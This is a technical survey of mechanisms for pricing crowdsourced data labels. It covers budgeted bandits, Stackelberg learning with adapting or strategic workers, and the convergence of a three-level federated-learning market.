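Ordinary bandit algorithms can settle on the wrong price when the buyer's money can run out. Suppose the buyer in the ten-worker example has 400 to spend over 100 rounds and can't keep what is left. An algorithm that maximizes the payoff per round will settle on a price of 3, spend 9 a round, and run out of money after 44 rounds with data worth about 1,464. At a price of 2, the buyer spends 4 a round, can buy in all 100 rounds, and gets data worth 2,637. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gives a general model for problems in which the learner has a limited supply of something besides time.

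Singla and Krause (2013) built a version for crowd work in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*. Workers arrive one at a time, and each does one task if the price covers their private cost. The buyer wants as many tasks done as its budget allows. With N workers, a budget of B and a share F(p) of workers who accept a price of p, the buyer gets the smaller of N · F(p), the number of tasks workers will do, and B/p, the number it can afford.

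Suppose 1,000 workers have costs spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the buyer's budget is $250. At 50 cents per task, 500 workers accept and the budget covers exactly 500 tasks. At 40 cents, only 400 accept, and at 60 cents, the budget runs out after 416 tasks.

The algorithm, BP-UCB, is not given F. It chooses from about 26 prices between one cent and a dollar, each 20 percent above the last. For each price, it adds a UCB bonus to the share of workers who have accepted so far, and caps the result at the share of workers the budget could cover at that price. It then offers the price with the highest capped value. At the start the bonuses are so large that only the budget matters, so the algorithm begins with very low offers and raises them as workers refuse. Starting low is sensible because a refusal uses up a worker but no money.

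Singla and Krause's bound splits the regret into three parts:

- **Gaps in the list.** The best price may fall between two prices on the list. With 20 percent steps, this can cost up to a sixth of the tasks.
- **Offers that are too low.** The number of wasted offers at each low price grows with the logarithm of the budget.
- **Offers that are too high.** The expected number at each high price stays below a fixed limit however large the budget is, because the buyer knows exactly how many tasks it could afford at that price.

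The first part grows in proportion to the budget unless the steps shrink as the budget grows. Singla and Krause suggest shrinking them almost in inverse proportion to the budget, but they don't account for the fact that a finer list has more prices, which are closer together and so harder to tell apart. Shrinking the steps more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the budget, would balance the two effects.

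To test BP-UCB on realistic costs, Singla and Krause surveyed 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk, asking how much they would want per month to show banner ads on their social network page. About 72 percent were willing, and the median request for 2012 was $30. The researchers then simulated workers arriving at a job, using these answers as the workers' costs. BP-UCB got over 180 percent more tasks done than an earlier posted-price method. They had to adjust the earlier method's settings by hand because the recommended ones would have needed an enormous pool of workers.

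Nobody in the survey had to turn down real money, though, and the replay was a fairly easy problem. So many of the requested amounts were low that the best strategy was to offer everyone the lowest amount. An algorithm that starts with low offers has an advantage in finding this strategy.

### When some data are worth more than others

Singla and Krause count every task as equally valuable. When tasks differ in value, a common approach is linear pricing, which *Repeated Descent* (2026) describes. The buyer estimates the total value it could get for its budget and offers each worker the same fraction of the value their work would add. A parcel company with $500 that expects to get data worth $4,000 would offer 12.5 cents per dollar of added value. If the company's estimate is too high, it offers too little and few people accept, while an estimate that is too low makes it overpay early and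 run out of money.

Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Singer (2012) showed in *Learning on a Budget* that posted prices can get a constant fraction of the best possible value if the workers' costs come from one distribution and only the number of workers hired matters. For data that differ from worker to worker, their guarantee weakened as the number of workers grew. Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* with a method that repeatedly checks whether its estimate of the total value is too low and revises it. A constant fraction is a weaker guarantee than vanishing regret, since a buyer could keep losing the same share of the value forever.

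*Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (2015) prices data used directly to train a model. It assumes workers can't fabricate data but may lie about their costs. Those costs can depend on the data, as when people with a rare illness want more for their medical records. The method uses the data bought so far to set the price of the next item. With a budget of B, its bound on the model's prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so halving the bound takes four times the money.

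### Paying for labels that nobody can check

The agents described so far can measure their reward, but a buyer of labels usually can't, because it doesn't know which labels are right. In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) have the agent estimate the accuracy of the labels before it computes its reward.

Their estimate uses Gibbs sampling. The algorithm starts with random guesses about the true answers. It then takes one photograph, works out from the current guesses about all the others how reliable each worker seems, and draws a new answer for that photograph with odds that reflect who labelled it how. It goes through all the photographs in this way many times and ignores the early passes. A worker's score on a photograph is the share of the remaining draws that agree with their label. The pay for that label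 is

a · (score − 0.5) + b,

where b is a fixed base and a is a scale that the agent sets each round.

With a at 10 cents and b at 1 cent, a score of 0.9 earns 5 cents, while random clicking, which scores 0.5 on average, earns 1 cent. Even base pay of 1 cent may be too high if workers can do as many labels as they like, because at the speeds assumed earlier, a random clicker would make $18 an hour and a careful worker $9.

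Hu and colleagues designed their own estimator because the popular ones strongly overestimated accuracy when the labels were poor. An agent that relied on those would get high accuracy estimates at low pay and learn to pay little. The error in the new estimator's measure of each worker's reliability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks, but only if most workers report honestly. If most of them lied, the algorithm could infer the opposite of the true labels, marking damaged boxes as undamaged and vice versa.

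The agent uses a form of Q-learning to choose the scale a from a list. Its state is the workers' average estimated reliability in the last round and the scale it used then. Workers in this model may adjust their effort gradually, so the state is useful for choosing the next scale, unlike in the phone-sensing simulation.

Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, give each worker a separate payment and allow for workers who choose their effort imperfectly or collude. Collusion defeats any method that estimates accuracy from agreement among workers, because if everyone agrees to click "undamaged", the estimated accuracy is 100 percent and the agent scores the round highly.

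Their remedy is an oracle, such as a trusted expert, that reveals the workers' true accuracy for a surcharge on that round's payments. The agent triggers the oracle by offering the lowest possible payment to more than a set share of the workers, which the system treats as a sign of uncertainty. Each check therefore cuts pay for much of the crowd, which real workers might well resent.

Since collusion is rare, the agent could easily learn too little from it. Dong and colleagues therefore train the agent more often on rounds where the estimated accuracies suddenly jumped, a typical sign that workers had started or stopped colluding.

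The tests used four sets of real labels, with simulated decisions about effort. On pictures of birds, with 10 tasks per step and no collusion, the buyer's payoff reached around 270, compared with around 200 for a version of Hu and colleagues' method. With 50 tasks per step, it reached almost 1,400, compared with 500 to 600 for the older method. Some of this gain probably comes from paying workers individually, which the older method can't do.

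The agent coped with collusion that happened at most once every 150 steps, but did worse when it was more frequent.

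## When a learning buyer reaches the leader's best price

In a phone-sensing simulation by Zhan and colleagues, a PPO agent came close to the Stackelberg equilibrium, but PPO doesn't guarantee this. An agent finds the leader's best price only if its reward reflects how workers respond once they have adapted to that price. A buyer who posts one price to short-sighted workers gets such a reward automatically. That reward is much harder to get if the price depends on what workers did earlier, or if the workers know that the buyer is learning.

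### Scoring the buyer after the workers have adapted

Gerstgrasser and Parkes state two conditions under which the policy that scores best in training is also the leader's best commitment:

1. For every policy the leader tries, the followers reach their best response to it.
2. The leader's score comes only from play against that best response.

Workers who respond at once to a posted price meet both conditions in every round, but workers who share a reward pool may not. When the five workers sharing a $100 pool kept correcting their guesses, they supplied only about five hours between them in one round. A buyer who judged the pool by that round would badly undervalue it.

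According to Gerstgrasser and Parkes, some well-known systems break one of the conditions. The AI Economist, which learns tax policies for a simulated economy, does not train the simulated citizens long enough for them to fully adapt. A method by Balaguer and co-authors counts the leader's rewards while the followers are still learning.

Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, tested what happens when the second condition fails. A leader and a follower each choose A or B, and the follower gets nothing unless they match. If both choose A, the leader gets 2 and the follower 0.001. If both choose B, the leader gets 1 and the follower 2. The leader should commit to A, since the follower still does better by matching, but a follower who learns by trial and error is slow to notice a difference of 0.001. Leaders whose score started after the follower's learning period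 got 2 in all 25 runs, while those whose score included that period got 2 in five runs and 1 in the rest.

A real buyer pays for data while workers adjust, so it may have good reason to include that period when it chooses a price. For a company that needs labels for only three rounds, a price that workers take ten rounds to notice is not the best one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues accept this as a valid goal, but it differs from finding the Stackelberg equilibrium.

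### Questions first, then the scored game

To meet both conditions with ordinary reinforcement learning, Gerstgrasser and Parkes split each training episode in two. In the first part, the followers query the leader's policy to see what it would do in various situations, then work out their best response. The leader gets no reward for its answers. In the second part, the leader plays the game for reward against followers who stick to that response. The learning algorithm treats both parts as one episode, so it can credit reward from the second part to the leader's answers in the first.

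*Stackelberg POMDP* combines this method with earlier work by Brero and co-authors. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part includes what the followers have learned so far. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best policy in this process is the leader's best commitment, given how the followers respond. The followers don't have to be perfectly rational, so if a program imitates the habits of real workers, such as stopping once they have earned a target sum, the leader learns the best commitment against those habits.

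The leader has to behave the same way in both parts of the episode, when it answers the follower's queries and when it plays the scored game. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One group of leaders received a signal showing which part of the episode they were in. These leaders gave answers that led the follower to cooperate, then defected in the scored game. They scored 0 per round, the highest payoff in the game, while leaders without the signal scored −0.8. Similarly, a data buyer could promise workers ten cents a label and then pay them two.

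The algorithm has to learn from the answers as well as from the scored game. Suppose careful work is worth 2 to the buyer, a bonus costs 1, and the buyer pays the bonus with probability p. A worker sees one payment drawn from this policy and works carefully if it includes the bonus. The buyer then draws again to decide what to pay for that work. The buyer's average payoff is 2p − p = p, which is highest when it always pays the bonus. But if the algorithm learned only from the scored part, it would treat the bonus as a pure cost, because the worker has already decided how to work by then.

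Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a game with these payoffs, starting from p = 0.5. After 1,000 updates, the leader's average payoff was 0.989 if the algorithm credited the draw that the follower had seen, and 0.011 if it did not. Without that credit, the algorithm makes the same mistake as a buyer who follows the naive gradient and keeps cutting the price.

### Threats that the leader never has to carry out

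It would be simpler to skip the questions and have followers respond at once to each new policy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that this can make learning fail. They construct a game in which neither Q-learning with a table nor policy gradient, which shifts a policy towards the actions that earned more, can find the leader's best policy. The players choose repeatedly, and each remembers only the other's last choice. The leader's payoff comes first:

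| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

Defecting always lowers the leader's payoff by 1, so it is useful only as a threat. If the leader cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, the follower's best response is to cooperate throughout, and the leader gets 0 every round.

Under that policy the follower never defects, so the leader gets no practice in responding to a defection. It meets defections only while it tries worse policies, to which the follower's best response is to defect every time. In those rounds the leader gets −2 for cooperating and −3 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate after a defection, which removes the threat. The follower then defects in every round, and the leader gets −2 a round. Changing the learning rate or the amount of exploration doesn't help.

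In each two-part episode, the followers ask what the leader would do after a defection. If the answer is "defect", cooperation follows for the whole game, and the algorithm can connect that cooperation to the answer. Evolutionary methods also work, because they vary whole policies and keep those with the best total score, without evaluating individual steps.

A single posted price avoids this problem because the buyer's whole policy is one number. Workers see it before they respond, so the payoff in that round is the payoff of the policy. Even an agent that bases each price on the last five rounds avoids the problem if workers look only at the current price.

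Suppose the parcel company pays ten cents a label but drops to two cents for a week after a careless batch, and workers know this. If the threat works, careless batches stop, so the agent gets no experience of cutting the price in response to them. It sees careless batches only under rules that fail to prevent them, and under those rules, cutting the price loses labels without improving the work. The agent may well learn to keep paying ten cents regardless of quality, which would make careless work profitable again.

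### When every step is a purchase

Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested their method on 12 two-player games, each repeated ten times per episode. It converged after about 50,000 steps, including those that trained the follower. Balaguer and co-authors reported similar scores at the end of a training run of 1.28 billion steps, though their method may have reached them sooner. The approach of Brero and co-authors, in which the followers learn afresh for every leader policy, needed at least 500,000 steps and was still well short of the best score in most of the harder games after two million.

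The saving comes from training the follower in advance. One simulated follower trains against many random leader policies, with the leader's answers to a fixed list of questions as part of its input. It can then respond well to each new policy as the leader learns, without further training.

Even 50,000 steps would cost the parcel company $25 million if each step were a round of 10,000 labels at five cents each. If each step were a single label, the search would cost $2,500, still five times the price of the 10,000 labels. A buyer looking for one price has an easier problem than the ones in these games, as the bandit example with five prices showed. But rules that react to workers' behaviour involve many more choices, and a buyer would want to test most of those choices in a simulator.

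The best evidence that a learning buyer can reach the leader's best price comes from a trading game that Gerstgrasser and colleagues built on the arcade game *Space Invaders*. One player receives five bullets and can fire them or sell them to the other, who earns ten times as much for each hit. In one version, the buyer commits to the most it will pay for each bullet. In tests, the simulated seller kept its bullets when this limit was 0.1 and sold all five when it was 0.2 or more. After about two million steps, buyers paid 0.235 on average, close to the lowest price at which the seller would sell. When the seller led instead, the average price was 0.656. The buyer learned to use its position as leader, though only against the one seller model it trained on.

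A simulator of crowd workers could easily be wrong. If the parcel company's simulator assumes an elasticity of supply of 1, when real workers have the 0.1 that Dube and colleagues estimated, the agent will learn to pay 6.8 cents instead of 1.8, and the company's payoff will be about 7 percent below its maximum. The opposite error costs the company more. If the simulator assumes 0.1 and the truth is 1, the agent will learn to pay 1.8 cents and get 3,600 labels instead of 13,600, and the company will lose about a third of its payoff.

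A learning buyer also tends to find errors in the simulator that work in its favour. If simulated workers keep labelling at half a cent because nobody has data on such low prices, the agent will probably learn to offer that price. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that a leader may exploit errors in the follower model and then fail with real followers. They recommend testing the policy in situations it did not train on, monitoring it in use and retraining it.

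A simulator also lets researchers clear the followers' memory between policies, which a buyer can't do with people. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes let a simulated follower keep what it had learned, the players could get stuck at the outcome the follower preferred.

### Learning from real responses

Some methods have guarantees without any model of the workers. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, study a seller who sees only what a customer buys at each price. In their simplest example, the customer values x units at √x and each unit costs the seller 1. The customer buys 1/(4p²) units at price p, so the seller's profit is

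1/(4p) − 1/(4p²).

The profit is not concave in the price, so the usual methods are not guaranteed to find its maximum. But as a function of the quantity sold, x, the profit is √x/2 − x, which is concave.

The same change of variable helps a data buyer. If workers supply Q = p² units at price p, the buyer's payoff is 24 ln(1 + p²) − p³, which is convex in price below about 0.83. Written in terms of quantity, the payoff is 24 ln(1 + Q) − Q^1.5, which is concave everywhere.

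The buyer can't choose a quantity directly, so the algorithm of Roth and colleagues works in two loops. An outer loop picks a target quantity, and an inner loop adjusts the price until the customer buys roughly that amount. The outer loop then uses the resulting profit to choose the next target. A data buyer would raise the price when supply fell short of the target and lower it when supply exceeded it. With several kinds of data, it would do this for each kind separately.

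Three assumptions matter most for a data buyer:

- Each extra unit must cost a worker more than the last, by at least some fixed amount. The quadratic model satisfies this, but a worker who finds every click equally easy does not.
- The buyer's payoff must be concave in the quantities. In the pricing problem, Roth and colleagues ensure this by assuming that rescaling the quantities rescales the customer's value by a predictable factor. If workers' costs have the same property, total pay is a fixed multiple of cost, as in the quadratic model.
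- Workers must respond to the current price alone. They may make small mistakes, and the method also tolerates random noise that averages out to zero.

The number of rounds grows only polynomially but can still be large. For d kinds of data, the outer loop needs about d^4.5 targets, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is around 1,400 for five kinds. Each target needs its own inner loop, and in the version that tolerates noise, halving the inner loop's permitted error multiplies the number of rounds by at least 16.

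*No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing* (Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader with several followers who compete with one another. The leader sees only its own cost after each round. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted cost and a margin of uncertainty for every possible price, and tries the price with the lowest plausible cost. UCB chooses from a list of prices in the same way, but a Gaussian process also uses each result to predict the cost at nearby prices.

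Maddux and colleagues prove that the leader's average regret falls towards zero with high probability under three conditions. The followers' game must have a single, stable equilibrium, and the followers must get close to it before the leader changes its price. Small changes in the followers' behaviour or in the price must also have only small effects on the leader's cost.

In one simulation, a city sets the price of charging electric cars in two districts and wants three ride-hailing companies to spread their cars evenly. The companies divide each district's revenue almost exactly as workers divide a shared reward pool. Setting the downtown price at twice the outskirts price gave an unevenness score of 0.22, where 0 is a perfect spread. After 25 rounds, including five with random prices, the best prices the city had tried gave a score of about 0.00006.

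This is quick, but each of those rounds includes as many steps as the companies need to settle. The simulation also used a narrower margin of uncertainty than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. It had only two prices to set, and with the most common type of Gaussian process, the regret bound gets worse with each additional price.

### Workers who hold back

Both guarantees assume that workers do what is best for them in the current round. A worker who knows that the buyer learns may refuse a good offer now to get a better one later.

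Suppose a specialist can label one batch of photographs for the parcel company in each of two weeks. A batch is worth $9 to the company. Labeling a batch costs the specialist either $2 or $6, with equal probability, and only the specialist knows which. When an offer leaves the specialist indifferent, assume the specialist does what the company wants.

If the company offers $2 in both weeks, it earns $14 from a $2 specialist and nothing from a $6 one, an average of $7. A learning buyer would try to earn more by offering $2 first and raising the offer to $6 if the specialist refuses. With short-sighted specialists, this earns $8.50 on average. But a patient $2 specialist makes no profit by accepting $2 twice, and makes $4 by refusing the first offer and accepting $6.

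| Company's rule | Profit from a $2 specialist | Profit from a $6 specialist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 in both weeks | $14 | $0 | $7.00 |
| $6 in both weeks | $6 | $6 | $6.00 |
| $2, then $6 after a refusal (short-sighted) | $14 | $3 | $8.50 |
| $2, then $6 after a refusal (patient) | $3 | $3 | $3.00 |
| $5, then $3 after acceptance or $6 after a refusal (patient) | $10 | $3 | $6.50 |

Under the last rule, the company pays the $2 specialist just enough to accept straight away, but it still earns less than it would by offering $2 twice. The company earns $3 on each batch it buys from a $6 specialist. A $2 specialist could behave like a $6 one and make $4 on that batch, so the company has to leave the $2 specialist at least $4 better off. Since both types are equally likely, buying the batch earns the company $1.50 on average and costs it $2 on average in extra pay to the $2 specialist.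 This is true in either week, whatever the company has learned by then.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result, a folk theorem the paper calls the No Learning Theorem. A seller faces one buyer whose value for an item is private and never changes. The seller knows how likely each value is, and commits in advance to a rule that sets each price from the buyer's past responses. If the buyer is strategic and patient, no such rule earns more on average than posting the best one-round price every time.

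The theorem also applies to a company buying from one worker with a fixed cost, because the purchase can be treated as a sale. The company could pay the worker the full $9 per batch and charge a fee for the right to do the work. An offer of $2 is then the same as a fee of $7. The right is worth $9 minus the worker's own cost, so the company is a seller facing a customer with a private value.

### When learning still pays

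The theorem does not cover impatient workers. Suppose the specialist counts next week's money at half its value. The company can then offer $4 in the first week, followed by $2 after acceptance or $6 after a refusal, and earn $7.50 on average. In this example, learning earns the company more than a fixed $2 offer as long as the specialist counts next week's money at less than three quarters of its value. Many crowd workers may never see the same buyer again, so they probably give that buyer's later offers even less weight.

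*No-Regret Learning for Stackelberg Equilibrium Computation in Newsvendor Pricing Games* (Liu and Rong, 2024) lists a bound that Haghtalab and co-authors proved for sellers whose customers look ahead to future rounds. One part of the bound grows with the factor 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the customer puts on the next round. The factor is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

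Having many workers also protects the buyer from workers who withhold data to raise the price. In the ten-worker example, suppose the buyer posts a price of 3, assumes that supply is proportional to price, and then sets the best price for the supply it saw. A worker who withholds everything in the first round loses 0.45 and raises the next price only to 3.14, which earns the worker an extra 0.04. The most profitable cut for one worker is about 4 percent of their supply, or about 0.4 percent with a hundred workers.

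The workers could do much better by acting together. If all ten supply half as much in the first round, the next price is 4 and each worker ends up 26 percent better off over the two rounds, while the buyer's payoff falls by 17 percent. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce. If the buyer's agent sets a separate price for each worker, as Zhan and colleagues' does, having many workers no longer protects the buyer, because each worker can raise their own price by supplying less.

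A buyer with only a few prices to choose from may also gain from learning. If the labelling site lets the company offer the specialist only $4 or $6, the best fixed offer is $6, and the company earns $6 over two weeks. If it offers $4, and then $6 only after a refusal, it earns $6.50 even if the specialist is patient. Albert and colleagues give a similar example of a seller who can charge only 22, 40 or 61, in which learning raises the average revenue per round from 23.3 to 26.2. In both examples, a leader who could choose any price would earn even more with a fixed price.

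### When the buyer can't keep its word

To earn $7, the parcel company has to offer $2 again after a refusal. By then it knows that the specialist's cost is $6 and that an offer of $6 would earn it $3. If it can't resist making that offer, and the specialist knows this, it earns $3 in total. It would do better to offer $6 in the first week, which both types accept, so the company learns nothing, and $2 in the second. It would then earn $6.50 on average over the two weeks.

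Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. Albert and colleagues cite two-period models in which a worker or firm deliberately produces less, because the leader would respond to good results with a more demanding schedule. Data workers who accept a low offer face the same drawback, since they show the buyer that they will work for low pay. A pricing program that updates after every round makes the problem worse, because workers can see that their refusals move the price.

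Albert and colleagues show that pricing is unusual among Stackelberg games. They prove that in games with randomly drawn follower payoffs, the chance that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows. This holds if the leader must commit and has no single action that is best whatever the follower does. In their proof, the leader plays the best fixed strategy until the last round, and only then acts on what the followers' choices have revealed. A follower who wants to mislead the leader must therefore make a worse choice in every earlier round to gain in only one.

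In the pricing game, a worker can mislead the company without losing anything, as when a specialist whose cost is $2 refuses an offer of $2. The company could offer a little more so that the specialist loses money by refusing, but over enough rounds to deter the specialist, the extra payments would total at least $4. If a data buyer also decides which tasks each worker gets, or how strictly to check the work, workers may lose by misleading it, and the buyer could then profit from what it learns.

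## A three-level market in which workers learn and prices follow

In most of the systems described so far, the buyer learns and the workers respond. In Cao and colleagues' model of federated learning, only the simulated workers learn, deciding step by step whether to collect data. A formula sets the budget at the top level of the market.

The market has three levels. A task publisher announces a total budget, which data buyers (whom Cao and colleagues call local model owners) share in proportion to their data. Workers collect the data and share what their own buyer pays. Suppose a software firm wants a model that spots damaged parcels, and four rival parcel companies each hire their own crowd to photograph parcels. The four companies are followers of the software firm and leaders of their workers.

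### The publisher's budget

Write R for the publisher's budget, M for the number of buyers, cᵢ for what buyer i pays its workers per unit of data, and C for the sum of these costs. The buyers are playing the shared-pool game of Yang and colleagues, so the publisher ends up paying a rate of

r = C/(M − 1)

per unit. The total amount of data is Q = R/r, and buyer i contributes

qᵢ = Q(1 − cᵢ/r).

The publisher values the data at λα ln(1 + βQ), where α and β describe how accuracy grows with data and λ turns accuracy into money. Putting R/r in place of Q gives a payoff of

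λα ln(1 + βR/r) − R.

One more unit of budget adds λαβ/(r + βR) to the value of the data. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best budget:

R = λα − r/β.

If r is above λαβ, the formula gives a negative budget and the publisher calls the task off.

Suppose λα is 10, β is 1 and each of the four buyers has a unit cost of 0.2. The rate is then 0.8/3, or 0.267, so the best budget is 9.73. The buyers contribute 36.5 units in total, or 9.1 each.

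| Fourth buyer's cost | Publisher's budget | Total data | Fourth buyer's data | Data from each of the others | Publisher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9.73 | 36.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 26.5 |
| 0.25 | 9.72 | 34.3 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 25.9 |
| 0.30 | 9.70 | 32.3 | 0 | 10.8 | 25.4 |

When the fourth buyer's cost is 0.3, the rate is also 0.3, so that buyer has nothing to gain and drops out. What each of the other three keeps after paying its workers then rises from 0.61 to 1.08. Competition gets harsher with more buyers. Among four, a buyer can have costs almost 50 percent above its rivals' and still take part, while among ten, costs 12.5 percent higher are enough to push it out.

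The budget barely changes across the table because it is close to λα whenever data are cheap. If all four costs doubled to 0.4, the publisher would still spend 9.47 but would get only 17.8 units.

Buyers also have fixed costs for computing and communication, which Cao and colleagues set at 4 per buyer. In the example, a buyer that keeps 0.61 after paying its workers would lose 3.39. Four equal buyers each keep a sixteenth of the budget, so they break even only if the budget is at least 64. The system would not remove a buyer for losing money, because it removes a buyer only when the formula gives it no data to contribute.

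This is easy to repair by removing any buyer whose payoff is negative, as *A Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does in an earlier version of the three-level market. The buyers should probably leave one at a time, though. With λα at 20, all four would lose money and quit together, although two of them could have made a profit.

The formulas also depend on buyers announcing their true costs. Suppose one of the four announces 0.1 when its cost is 0.2. The other three then expect tough competition and cut their data from 9.1 units to 6.0. The buyer that lied can contribute 11.7 units and keep 1.52 instead of 0.61. A publisher could prevent this only by checking what the buyers pay their workers.

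### How the workers decide

Each buyer's workers play a game of many steps. At each step, a worker's program sees how tired every worker is and what fraction of the buyer's budget is left, and chooses whether to collect data. A worker who takes part doesn't choose how much to collect, because the simulation draws the amount from a bell curve. The reward has three parts:

- a share of the remaining budget, in proportion to the data collected;
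- a base reward of θ(1 − B′/B), where B is the buyer's budget and B′ is what remains of it;
- minus a cost for fatigue, which depends on how much the worker has already contributed.

A worker who declines gets a fixed negative reward.

The base reward starts at zero and is highest when the budget has run out. Cao and colleagues don't explain who pays it then, or how the budget lasts for more than one step. If the shares are fractions of each step's data, they add up to 1, and the first step uses up the whole budget.

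The workers learn with APPO, an asynchronous form of PPO. APPO builds on IMPALA, which *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as separating acting from learning. Many copies of the simulation run at once and send their records to a central learner, which updates the policy. The copies fetch the latest policy only from time to time, so some records come from an older one. *IMPALA* (2018) corrects for this by weighting each record by how likely the current policy is to take the recorded action, relative to the older policy, and caps the weights so that a few records cannot dominate.

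APPO adds PPO's limit on how much the policy can change. Ray, an open-source library for distributed training, implements APPO as a variant of IMPALA that by default trains on each batch up to twice.

Cao and colleagues trained 20 workers for 1,000 episodes with each algorithm. The rewards levelled off in both cases, and APPO's policy did slightly better, so they used it in their later experiments. One would expect a small gap, since the two algorithms share most of their design. The level rewards show only that the workers had stopped improving, which is not enough to call the policy optimal, as Cao and colleagues do.

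### Searching for the budget that brings in the data

The upper-level formulas give the amount of data each buyer should contribute. The buyer then uses binary search to find the payment that makes its workers deliver that amount. It starts with a range from zero to the publisher's budget and tries the midpoint. If the workers deliver more than the target, it discards the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. It repeats this until the delivery is close enough to the target.

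Suppose a buyer's target is 9.1 units and its workers have the quadratic costs of the earlier examples. Then what a buyer pays per unit rises in proportion to the amount of data. If 9.1 units cost 0.2 each, the search goes like this:

| Trial | Budget for the workers | Units delivered | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.87 | 14.9 | Lower |
| 2 | 2.43 | 10.5 | Lower |
| 3 | 1.22 | 7.5 | Higher |
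| 4 | 1.83 | 9.1 | Stop |

The first three trials are free with simulated workers. A buyer who ran the search on real people would pay 10.3 over the four trials and have an income of 2.43 from the publisher.

Binary search works only if a larger budget always brings in more data. Cao and colleagues assume this without showing it, and it may not hold even in their simulation. The workers' programs receive only the fraction of the budget that is left, so a program trained with a budget of 2 cannot detect that the budget is now 4. Unless the workers retrain them for every trial, the programs may behave the same way whatever the buyer offers. Cao and colleagues don't mention retraining, and they describe reusing the trained model. Adding the size of the budget to the programs' inputs would fix this.

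Randomness in the amount of data causes a smaller problem. If an unlucky draw makes the workers miss the target at a budget that was high enough, the search permanently discards the half of the range that contains the answer. Averaging several runs per trial would make this rare. Real workers could break the assumption if many were target earners, like some in Horton and Chilton's experiments.

The search also has no way to stop if the target is more than the workers can collect. It keeps raising the budget towards R, the publisher's entire budget, but the workers still miss the target. If a buyer's workers can deliver at most 5 units, the search raises the budget to about 9.73, so each unit costs 1.95, almost ten times what the other buyers pay. In the next round the formula gives this buyer a negative target, and the buyer has to leave.

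Huang and colleagues avoid this by capping each buyer's target at what its workers can collect. With the cap, the buyer in the example would get its 5 units for about 0.55, or 0.11 per unit, and would stay in the market.

### Resetting each buyer's cost

The unit costs that go into the formulas are only guesses at first, so an outer loop corrects them. Each round has five steps:

1. The buyers announce their unit costs.
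2. The publisher computes its budget.
3. Each buyer computes its target, and leaves for good if the target is zero or negative.
4. The remaining buyers run the binary search.
5. Each buyer resets its unit cost to its payments divided by the data its workers delivered.

The loop ends when no buyer changes its target.

The payments in step 5 should be the amounts the workers received. Cao and colleagues call this number the total expenditure in one place and the workers' total reward in another, but a worker's reward in the simulation has fatigue subtracted and includes the penalty for declining. Using the reward would make the data look cheaper than they are.

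Each round turns one list of unit costs into another, so this is a fixed-point iteration, like the buyer's repeated price changes in the ten-worker example. It settles when a round leaves the costs unchanged. Whether it converges depends on how strongly the targets and costs respond to each other.

In the example with four equal buyers, if all four costs are 1 percent too high, each target falls by about 1.03 percent. But if one buyer's cost is 1 percent too high and another's is 1 percent too low, the first buyer's target falls by 3 percent and the second's rises by 3 percent, because the lower-cost buyer takes business from the higher-cost one. With M equal buyers, these two targets move by M − 1 percent.

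Now let ε be the elasticity of supply, so that 1 percent more data raises the unit cost by 1/ε percent. Each round then multiplies small differences between buyers by

−(M − 1)/ε.

With four buyers, the loop settles only if ε is above 3. If the workers' costs are constant per unit of data, as in the model of Yang and colleagues, the unit cost doesn't depend on the target, so the loop settles as soon as every buyer has measured its cost. If the workers have quadratic costs, ε is 1 and each round triples the differences.

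This can remove a good buyer. Suppose all four buyers have identical workers with quadratic costs and a correct unit cost of 0.2, but the first buyer starts with a guess of 0.22.

| Round | First buyer's cost | Cost of each of the others | First buyer's target | Target of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.200 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.209 | 15.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.160 | −8.7 | 14.7 |

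In the third round the first buyer leaves, although its workers are as good as any other buyer's. It can't come back when its cost falls, because exits are permanent.

Permanent exits do prevent one kind of cycle. In one of Ghosh and Goldberg's examples, one contestant's cost is 6.25 times the other's, and the two never settle. The lower-cost contestant raises its effort until the other gives up, then cuts its effort because it has no rival, and the other returns. But a system could let buyers return without restarting this cycle, for example by readmitting a buyer only if its cost has been below the publisher's rate for several rounds.

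The simplest fix is for each buyer to move its cost only part of the way towards the newly measured one. In the example, moving a third of the way brings all the costs within 1 percent of 0.2 after two rounds. With M buyers and quadratic costs, the step has to be smaller than 2/M, so ten buyers could each move less than a fifth of the way.

In a better method by Huang and colleagues, each buyer searches within the round for the unit cost at which the data it wants equal the data its workers supply, instead of correcting its cost from one round to the next. They prove that the unit cost rises with the workers' fatigue, so more data always cost more per unit and there is only one such cost. In the example with four buyers and quadratic costs, each round reduces an error to at most about 42 percent of its previous size, with no limit on the step size.

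### What happened in the convergence run

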